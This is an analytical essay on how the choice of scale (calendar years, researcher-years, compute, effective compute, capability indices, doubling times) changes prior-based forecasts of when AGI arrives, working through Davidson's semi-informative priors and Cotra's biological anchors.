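All these forecasts assume that the chance of success per year stays the same. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (2023) uses this assumption to predict how many of 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures will be solved within five years, based only on how many years each has been open. Its 90% interval is 11 to 24.

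AI has since changed how quickly people solve such problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859 and solved in November 2026. At the start of 2026, Laplace's rule with yearly trials would have given it about a 0.6% chance of being solved that year. The rule counts every year since 1859 equally, although mathematicians had no such AI systems for almost all of that time.

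## Years, researcher effort or compute: one forecast on three scales

Laplace's rule, applied to years, gives a year with a handful of AI researchers the same weight as a year with tens of thousands. One remedy is to count effort instead of time. In the report that applied Laplace's rule to AGI, Davidson also forecasts AGI by 2036 on three scales. His central estimates, from 2021, are 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years (one person's research for one year), and 15% using the compute of the largest training run. The estimates differ partly because of the scales and partly because he changes other inputs along with them.

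### Four inputs

Davidson calls his priors "semi-informative" because they use some knowledge of how long ambitious research takes, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Each prior has four inputs:

- The trial definition is the amount of time or effort that counts as one trial.
- The start date is the point from which failures count.
- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial.
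- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. The more there are, the less each failure matters.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Under this rule, 64 yearly failures lower the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/66. Davidson's central starting value is 1/300, and the same 64 failures lower it only to 1/364, so his low forecast comes mainly from the starting value rather than the record of failure.

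The comparisons behind Davidson's 1/300 include 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved in a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he gives a field like AI a 25% chance of success in its first century, which corresponds to 1/300 per year at the start. Notable mathematical conjectures suggest a higher value, about 1/170. Davidson describes all these arguments as fairly weak and says that a reasonable estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more. In its explanation of the framework, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the research institute Epoch AI judges that the choice of comparisons makes a very large difference to the result.

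To choose the number of virtual successes, he considers what a reasonable person would conclude from failure. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1/100 per year and 50 years pass without success. With 0.1 virtual successes, the chance drops to 1/600, which he finds far too large a change because 50 failures are not very surprising at the starting odds. With ten, it drops only to 1/105, which he finds too small a change. He prefers a value between 0.5 (as in the Jeffreys prior) and 1, and mostly uses 1.

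A reader of Davidson's summary post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, objected that a low first-trial probability might count the same evidence twice. The reader argued that we know AGI is very ambitious from the 65 years of research that haven't produced it, and the calculation already counts those years as failures. Davidson replied that automating nearly all labour would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too. But he conceded that knowing about the failure may have influenced his range, in which case his values are too low.

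### Laplace's one half on different scales

Changing the quantity we count can affect the forecast far more than changing a trial from a year to a month, which hardly mattered after 64 years. When Davidson kept Laplace's first-trial probability of one half and varied only the trial definition, the resulting probability of AGI by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%.

The 71% comes from treating each researcher-year as a trial. With a large number of trials, Laplace's rule reduces to the continuous-time formula, with effort in place of time:

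1 − (effort by 2020)/(effort by 2036)

For years since 1956, this gives 20%. For researcher-years, an answer of 71% implies that the total grows about 3.4-fold between 2020 and 2036. Most of the AI research done by 2036 would then take place in those 16 years, and so would most of the chances of success.

We could instead count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. If the total grows by the same percentage every year, each year contains the same number of trials, and the answer is again 20%, whatever the growth rate. Davidson uses percentage increases for both researcher-years and compute because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires.

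### From years to researcher-years

Davidson doesn't choose a new prior for each scale. He converts the one he already has, much as the change-of-variables rule converts a density.

The value of 1/300 per year came from looking at other research fields, so he first estimates that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He then sets the chance of success for each 1% increase in researcher-years so that a field growing at 4.3% gets the same forecasts as it did with calendar years. To count how many such increases AI research has had, he assumes that researcher-years grow by about 11% a year, as the number of AI papers had over two decades.

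A total that grows by 11% a year increases as much in one year as it would in about 2.5 years at 4.3%. The 64 years of AI research up to 2020 therefore count as 159 typical years, and the next 16 count as 40. The first-year chance of 1/300 again adds 299 years of failure, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

If AI research had grown at 4.3%, the forecast would have been 4.2%, the same as with calendar years. The forecast therefore doubles because AI research was growing faster than a typical field, not because of the switch to researcher-years itself.

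Uncertainty about the growth rates affects the forecast as much as the change of scale does. Estimates of AI research growth in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21%, which leads to forecasts between 3.2% and 11%. If a typical field grows at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the central forecast drops from 8% to 5%.

This method makes the forecasts consistent, but it gives the calendar year a special role, because Davidson set the first-trial probability on that scale. He suggests that one could instead start from how many researcher-years other ambitious projects took. Those data might lead to a different prior, which would change the forecast in years when converted back.

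### From researcher-years to compute

On the third scale, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. Davidson would have preferred the total compute used in AI research, but the largest run is easier to measure and forecast.

To convert the prior, he bases an exchange rate between research and compute on an OpenAI study of image recognition. The study found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 44-fold in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as worth five doublings of compute. At 4.3% growth, research takes 16.5 years to double. Five doublings of compute are 1.5 orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude is worth about 11 typical years.

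The compute scale starts at the amount of compute that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest training run had risen by 6.7 orders of magnitude, from one dollar to the $4.6 million that OpenAI spent on its language model GPT-3. For 2036, Davidson assumes that the price falls another 100-fold and the largest run costs either $100 million or $100 billion. That run would then use 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3.

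We can now put all his scales into the same unit, years of growth in a typical research field:

| Scale | Typical years up to 2020 | Typical years from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years, growing at 11% | 159 | 40 | 8.0% |
| Largest run, $100 million in 2036 | 193 | 37 | 6.9% |
| Largest run, $100 billion in 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

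Each chance is the third column divided by the sum of the second column, the third column and 299. The chances in the two compute rows average just under 10%.

The exchange rate is a weak point because it comes from a single task. If one doubling of research is worth only one doubling of compute, the two compute forecasts become 13% and 22%. If it is worth ten doublings, they become 4.4% and 8.1%.

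### The effect of a later start date

Davidson's central figure for compute is 15% rather than 10% because he averages the model above with three others based on rough estimates of computation in biology. He assumes the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Two weeks at that rate comes to about 10²¹ FLOP, which he treats as the least compute needed to run and debug a brain-sized AGI. Thirty years, roughly the time a person takes to grow up and learn, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed 10⁴¹ FLOP.

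| Model | Counting starts at | Basis of the prior | $100 million | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted from researcher-years | $1 of compute in 1956 | 1/300 in the first year | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | $1 of compute in 1956 | Even chance by 10²⁴ FLOP | 9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 10²¹ FLOP | Even chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10²¹ FLOP | Flat over orders of magnitude up to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 15% | 29% |

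The last two columns give the chance of AGI by 2036 for each level of spending.

The lifetime anchor puts the even chance at far less compute than the evolutionary anchor does, yet it gives lower forecasts for 2036 because its count starts in 1956. That start includes almost 18 orders of magnitude of compute without success before 2020, compared with only about 2.5 for the evolutionary anchor, whose count starts at 10²¹ FLOP. If the evolutionary anchor kept its first-trial probability but counted from 1956, its forecasts would fall from 13% and 22% to 8% and 14%.

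To compare the scales fairly, we can give each an early and a late start while keeping the prior equivalent to 1/300 per year. For calendar years and researcher-years, Davidson's late start is 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy hardware that matched his estimate of the brain's speed. For compute, his late start is 10²¹ FLOP.

| Scale | Start in 1956 | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4% | 5% |
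| 1% increases in researcher-years | 8% | 10% |
| 1% increases in the largest run, averaged over both spending levels | 10% | 14% |

With the 1956 start, changing from years to compute raises the forecast by just over five percentage points, about half of the gap between Davidson's 4% and 15%. The rest comes from the later start date, which he uses in two of the four compute models, and from the biological estimates.

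A late start is easier to defend for compute than for the other scales. If AGI needs at least as much computation as a brain, we learn very little from the failure of programs that used much less. But this argument relies on a claim about how AGI works, the kind of claim the framework was meant to leave out, and Davidson acknowledges that the biological estimates depart from the framework's spirit.

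The number of virtual successes also matters more when a scale has many past failures. With a 1956 start, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the central forecast from 4.2% to 3.6% for calendar years and from 7.9% to 5.8% for researcher-years.

### A log-uniform prior over compute

The log-uniform model is the closest of the four to the flat priors of earlier sections. It applies if we are fairly confident that AGI needs more than 10²¹ FLOP and less than 10⁴¹, and have no reason to favour any order of magnitude in between.

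A footnote in the version published by Open Philanthropy gives the arithmetic. There are 20 orders of magnitude between the limits, so each would get 5% of the probability. Davidson reserves 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, which leaves 4% for each order. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and wasn't AGI, which rules out roughly the first 2.5 orders (Davidson uses 2.7). Spreading their probability over the remaining possibilities raises 4% to about 4.5%. With low spending, compute grows by 3.3 orders by 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 3.3 × 4.5%, or about 15%. With high spending, it grows by 6.3 orders and the chance is 28%, or 29% in Davidson's table.

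These figures depend heavily on using the logarithm. A prior flat over FLOP between the same limits would put 90% of its probability in the last order of magnitude, from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴¹. With high spending, the largest run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and under this prior the chance that this is enough would be about 1 in 190 billion.

The log-uniform model also responds to failure differently from the trial-based models. Each failure removes one of a limited number of possibilities, so the chance of AGI in the next order of magnitude rises, whereas in a trial-based model that chance falls because each failure makes AGI look harder.

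Davidson recommends the log-uniform prior when we have an upper limit, because trial-based models handle upper limits badly. Suppose that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and that we are 90% sure it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. To leave only 10% of the probability above 10⁴⁰, a trial-based model with one virtual success must put more than half of it below 10²³, because the model's distribution has such a long tail.

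### Training runs since GPT-3

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. We can compare it with the growth that Davidson assumed for the whole period from 2020 to 2036, including the $1 billion that he used in his overall estimate:

| Spending on the largest run in 2036 | Its compute | Share of the assumed orders of magnitude already used |
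|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 97% |
| $1 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 74% |
| $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 51% |

Developers have therefore used almost all the growth available under the low assumption and half the growth available under the high one. These shares also depend on the scale. Measured in FLOP, Grok 4 reached 77% of the compute in the first row, 8% in the second and less than 0.1% in the third.

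The true record may be higher. Epoch AI notes that developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, so it has to infer some models' compute.

Larger runs are also becoming possible. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Each takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so three months at full capacity would exceed the 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the second row. But companies may not want to use their chips this way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, which the company also needs for experiments and serving its users.

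According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continued after Grok 4, the largest run would reach Davidson's high assumption in about four and a half years. If it held from 2020 to 2036, compute would grow by 11 orders of magnitude. The log-uniform model would then have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 50%, and the model converted from researcher-years would have put it at 20%. Such growth may well be unsustainable, but the calculation shows that the compute forecast can matter as much as the prior.

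### After another failed trial

Grok 4 did not meet Davidson's definition of AGI, so in his framework it adds 3.2 orders of magnitude of failure. The three models below respond as follows:

| Model | Chance for the next factor of ten, after GPT-3 | The same, after Grok 4 | Chance of AGI between Grok 4 and 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted from researcher-years | 2.2% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 4.3% | 3.7% | 11% |
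| Log-uniform | 4.4% | 5.2% | 16% |

The failure only slightly changes the chances for the next factor of ten, in opposite directions. In the log-uniform model, the probability that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP also rises, from the original 20% to 26%. The chance of AGI before 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP falls in every model, mainly because developers have already covered half the distance to that level.

None of these calculations takes into account what Grok 4 could do. They would count a system that fell just short of AGI as the same failure as one that could barely write a sentence. Davidson left out such evidence deliberately because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He accepts that this makes his near-term forecasts too high, since AI systems in 2021 were far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 reduces his overall estimate for 2036, an average over the scales, from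 8% to 4.6%.

But evidence about capabilities can also raise a forecast. If each new model does a larger share of human work than the last, a run that falls short of AGI may still be a reason to expect AGI sooner, but in a trial-based model it can only be a reason to expect AGI later. The compute scale also leaves out improvements in algorithms. If a developer trains a much better model with no more compute than the previous record, the run doesn't count as a trial.

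## Physical compute, effective compute or a capability index

Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows much faster than physical compute. A flat prior over its orders of magnitude can therefore put a large probability on the next few years, but the forecaster first has to decide how to measure effective compute.

### From orders of magnitude to years

Suppose that AGI arrives when effective compute passes an unknown threshold, and let x be the number of orders of magnitude gained from now on. If we know how x grows with time t, the change-of-variables rule converts a density over the threshold into a density over dates:

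p(t) = p(x) × dx/dt

The probability per year equals the probability per order of magnitude multiplied by the orders of magnitude gained per year. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year, so one that triples every year gains 0.48.

If the prior is flat over x, each year's probability is proportional to how much x grows that year, so years of faster growth get more probability.

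Suppose that AGI needs at most ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a 10% chance that the threshold lies in each one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares two growth rates for effective compute: 3.6-fold a year, assumed in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, and 10.7-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's later data. Current estimates are higher still. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 50-fold, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, a year.

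| Prior | Growth of effective compute | Orders gained in four years | Chance of AGI in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over the next 50 years | Not used | Not used | 8% |
| Flat over the next ten orders | 3.6-fold a year | 2.2 | 22% |
| Flat over the next ten orders | 10.7-fold a year | 4.1 | 41% |
| Flat over the next ten orders | 50-fold a year | 6.8 | 68% |

While the growth rate is constant, a prior that is flat over orders of magnitude is also flat over years. At 50-fold growth a year, effective compute covers ten orders of magnitude in 5.9 years, so the last row spreads the probability evenly over 5.9 years instead of 50. The results of 8% and 68% differ only because the priors cover different ranges.

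When growth in effective compute changes, the distribution over years no longer has the same shape as the distribution over orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for six years and by a fifth of an order a year after that. Under the prior, the chance that AGI arrives is 10% in each of the first six years and 2% in each of the next 20. Someone who reaches the sixth year without AGI should give that year a 20% chance, because half of the original probability was on the first five years. If AGI still hasn't arrived a year later, the chance for the seventh year is only 5%.

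### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy used this kind of conversion. Earlier forecasters had also compared computers with the brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on biological comparisons, such as the computation done by a human brain or by evolution as a whole, and combined them in a weighted average. She then projected when effective compute would reach the required amount, with a median date of about 2050.

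Astral Codex Ten's review draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox and concludes that the growth rates caused most of the error. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, but the later data gave a factor of 3. Measured in orders of magnitude, this gap accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth. Most of the rest comes from physical compute, partly because she did not allow for longer training runs.

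Cotra's main source on algorithms was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. It implied an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this estimate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains.

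Errors in the growth rate can matter more than errors in the amount of compute required. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only one or two years. Astral Codex Ten notes that using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes Cotra's result. By contrast, when Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's later model, which adds the effect of AI on AI research, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

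The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized it for treating compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as single values rather than distributions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected more fundamentally that a new paradigm might make the whole scale irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by 2026.

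### This decade or much later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that the chance of AGI per year was unusually high at the time. He thought AGI was unlikely to need less compute than an insect's brain uses, and equally unlikely to need more than a brute-force repetition of evolution. Between these limits he would use a "pretty uniformish prior", with weight on 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations.

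Shulman then looked at how fast developers were moving through this range. The compute used by machine learning systems had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, with a little more than half of that growth before 2010. The rest took only 13 years, so the growth had become about four times as fast. He expected the scale-up to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in about ten years. A uniform prior over those orders then puts about half of the probability on that period, assuming people will build AGI at all.

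*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the argument to effective compute. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought it a fallacy to concentrate so much probability on a single decade, but later decided that our uncertainty should be over orders of magnitude rather than years. He expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years to 2027 and by more than ten over the decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law at its best.

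He also expected growth to slow in the early 2030s. By then a single computing cluster might cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, which he thought was close to the feasible limit. Designers would have made most of the one-time gains from specializing chips for AI, and companies would already employ much of the available research talent. He wrote that AGI "might be a long way out" if the scale-up doesn't produce it.

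The size of the effect depends on how many orders of magnitude remain. In the earlier example, where growth falls from one order a year to a fifth of an order a year after six years, ten remaining orders give a 60% chance of AGI during the fast period and a median in year five. With 20 remaining orders, the chance is 30% and the median falls in year 26. In both cases, each year of fast growth is more likely to bring AGI than any later year. Aschenbrenner reaches a similar conclusion, that people can disagree about the median but the most likely year is late in this decade. This conclusion requires the range of possible thresholds to begin near present levels. Shulman said he would have lowered his near-term probability in 2005 because nothing then looked close to AGI.

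There is some evidence for the predicted slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold. A few companies can outgrow the total only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that increasing their share will become harder within a few years, and notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In the debate described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil similarly argues that past breakthroughs relied on nine orders of magnitude of growth in a decade, which may be unsustainable.

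A slowdown in hardware might slow software too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that computing power for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. With the current figures, effective compute would then grow by 0.85 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.7, compared with 1.35 if software kept its pace.

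However, their assumption rules out a large acceleration from AI systems that do the research themselves. Aschenbrenner expects such systems to add five or more orders of magnitude in a single year after AGI, but even partial automation before AGI could offset some of the slowdown. If it offset all of the slowdown, the probability assigned to each year would not fall in the 2030s.

### Measuring effective compute

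If we plot the capability of models trained by the same method against the logarithm of their training compute, better software moves the curve to the left. The efficiency gain used in effective compute is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of capability, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it.

The calculation requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable, and an old method to serve as the reference. Researchers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but models soon reach the top score on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that the model's score on the benchmark is

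1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The data don't fix the zero point or the unit of C, so Ho and colleagues set both with the WinoGrande benchmark.

The conversion from capability to compute uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of models that differ in size but share a training method. On average, ten times as much training compute raised C by 0.39. At fixed compute, better software raised C by about 0.30 a year, which is equivalent to 0.77 orders of magnitude more compute, or a sixfold increase. The estimate is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and 20-fold using only the Llama 3.1 models. Including the uncertainty in each estimate, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

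Other methods disagree even more. In Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses another capability index and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about threefold and fourfold. The following table combines some of these with fivefold growth in training compute and again assumes ten orders to cover:

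| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Orders of effective compute per year | Chance of AGI in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 1 | 0.70 | 28% |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.48 | 59% |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.70 | 68% |
| MIRI | About 60 | 2.46 | 98% |

Across Epoch AI's 80% interval for the gain, from 2-fold to 50-fold, the chance ranges from 40% to 96%. But the rows don't all measure the same ten orders of magnitude. If software improves very quickly on one metric, AGI may also be further away on that metric, so a forecaster has to measure the growth rate and the remaining distance on the same scale.

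### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

An efficiency gain is a single number only if the old and new curves are parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Together, the improvements tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in language models between 2012 and 2023.

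Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains when they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that all the changes they considered produced a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes that depend on scale, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

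Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the extrapolation goes up to 10²³ FLOP. The experiments also leave out most improvements in training data, which Epoch AI considers an important source of progress.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of reference algorithm changes the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with one further efficiency improvement. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

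If error falls as a power of compute for both Transformers and LSTMs, the compute an LSTM needs to reach a given capability is proportional to a power of the compute a Transformer needs. A log-uniform prior then stays log-uniform when the reference design changes from one to the other, just as a log-uniform prior over the side of a cube is also log-uniform over its volume.

But the range has to change too. Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. This is 0.61 orders of magnitude a year in Transformer terms, and the extra 63% makes it 0.82 in LSTM terms. Ten orders on the Transformer scale become 13.5 on the LSTM scale, so both scales give a 6.1% chance of AGI a year. Using the LSTM growth rate but keeping the range at ten orders would give about 8%.

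### Capability indices, time horizons and automated tasks

We could also put the flat prior directly on a capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure. In 2026 the AI Futures Project replaced effective compute with the ECI as the default display in its forecasting model, because effective compute needs a capability metric anyway. In the project's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the ECI, so a prior that is flat over the ECI is also flat over the logarithm of effective compute.

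Using the index avoids the uncertain conversion from capability to compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. If the prior is flat over the next 140 points, the chance of AGI is 10% a year at the faster rate and 4.3% at the slower one.

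But it is hard to say how many points AGI would require. The scale's spacing also depends on the assumed formula and the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight, although the questions and answers stay the same. This is a version of the partition problem that Keynes found with countries.

Another measure is the time horizon, developed by the research organization METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Whitfill and colleagues model the time horizon as a power of effective compute. In two families of models, they found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, levelling off somewhat at the top. If the power law holds, a log-uniform prior over the time horizon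 agrees with a log-uniform prior over effective compute.

The AI Futures Project instead expects each doubling of the time horizon to generally need less additional effective compute than the last. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some finite level of capability. The two log-uniform priors would then disagree.

A prior could also be flat over the share of tasks that AI can automate. Davidson's later model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute separates 20% automation from 100%. If the share rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as compute grows, this prior puts more probability on the middle of the compute range than on either end.

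To compare these scales, suppose again that the threshold lies somewhere in the next ten orders of effective compute. Over those orders, the time horizon doubles ten times and the automated share rises from 1% to 99% along a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

| Prior flat over | Probability that the threshold lies in the first 2.5 orders |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of effective compute | 25% |
| ECI | 25% |
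| Logarithm of time horizon, if every doubling needs the same number of orders | 25% |
| Logarithm of time horizon, if each doubling needs 10% fewer orders than the last | 17% |
| Share of tasks automated | 8% |
| Time horizon in hours, if every doubling needs the same number of orders | 0.5% |

The automated share rises from 1% to 9% over the first 2.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and from 9% to 91% over the next five. A flat prior over the share therefore puts 83% of the probability on those middle five orders, while a flat prior over the logarithm of effective compute puts 50% there.

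## Growth rates or doubling times in trend and takeoff models

A forecaster needs a growth rate to turn orders of magnitude of effective compute into dates, and that rate is usually uncertain too. A flat prior over the growth rate gives different dates from a flat prior over the doubling time, which is inversely proportional to it. Takeoff models contain a similar pair of reciprocals, the amount software improves per unit of research and the amount of research needed per unit of improvement.

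### A flat prior over doubling time

A quantity with growth rate g has the doubling time T = (ln 2)/g. Differentiating gives |dT/dg| = (ln 2)/g², so by the change-of-variables rule

p(g) = p(T) × (ln 2)/g²

If p(T) is constant, the density over the growth rate g is proportional to 1/g², so doubling the growth rate cuts the density to a quarter. A flat prior over doubling time therefore favours slow growth, because a small step in the growth rate covers more months of doubling time when growth is slow. Going from 1 to 1.1 doublings a year shortens the doubling time by 1.1 months, while going from 3 to 3.1 shortens it by 0.13 months.

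Suppose that AI software has to double in efficiency ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, and that each doubling takes between 4 and 12 months. Equivalently, efficiency doubles between one and three times a year. How likely is it that the doubling time is under 6 months, so that all ten doublings take less than five years?

A flat prior over doubling times from 4 to 12 months gives a 25% probability that the doubling time is under 6 months, because 4 to 6 months covers two of the eight months in the range. A log-uniform prior gives ln(6/4)/ln(12/4), or 37%. A flat prior over doublings per year gives 50%, because the range is then one to three doublings a year, and a 6-month doubling time is two doublings a year, the midpoint.

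| Prior flat over | Chance that the doubling time is under 6 months | Median doubling time | Average time for ten doublings | Median growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 25% | 8.0 months | 80 months | 180-fold |
| Logarithm of either | 37% | 6.9 months | 73 months | 400-fold |
| Doublings per year | 50% | 6.0 months | 66 months | 1,000-fold |

In the last row, the average growth rate is two doublings a year. At that rate, ten doublings take 60 months, but the average time is 66 months because slow growth adds more time than fast growth saves. A forecaster who calculates a date from the average growth rate therefore gets an earlier date than one who averages the dates.

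The time until arrival equals the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. If we know the number of doublings, a flat prior over the doubling time is also a flat prior over the arrival date. A flat prior over the growth rate makes earlier dates more likely, with a density inversely proportional to the square of the time until arrival.

The choice between a flat prior over doubling time and a flat prior over growth rate matters more when the range is wider. Suppose the longest possible doubling time is k times the shortest. A log-uniform prior has its median at the geometric mean of the two. The chance of a doubling time below that point is 1/(1 + √k) if the prior is flat over doubling time and √k/(1 + √k) if it is flat over growth rate. These chances are 48% and 52% for k = 1.2, 37% and 63% for k = 3, and 9% and 91% for k = 100. Good data on a trend can therefore make the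 choice almost irrelevant by narrowing the range.

Disagreements about the trend itself can also matter much more than the choice between growth rates and doubling times. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the algorithmic progress assumed in an older Epoch AI model with forecasts from a tournament. Epoch AI's range was 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, or doubling times of 10.3 to 4.8 months. Averaging the two ends of that range as growth rates gives a doubling time of 6.6 months, while averaging them as doubling times gives 7.6 months. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a range of 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or doubling times of 40 to 18 months.

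### Lognormal priors and averages

A lognormal distribution is a bell curve over the logarithm of a quantity. Converting doubling time to growth rate only changes the sign of the logarithm and shifts it by a constant, so a lognormal prior over doubling time is also a lognormal prior over growth rate. The two descriptions give the same probabilities, as they do with a log-uniform prior.

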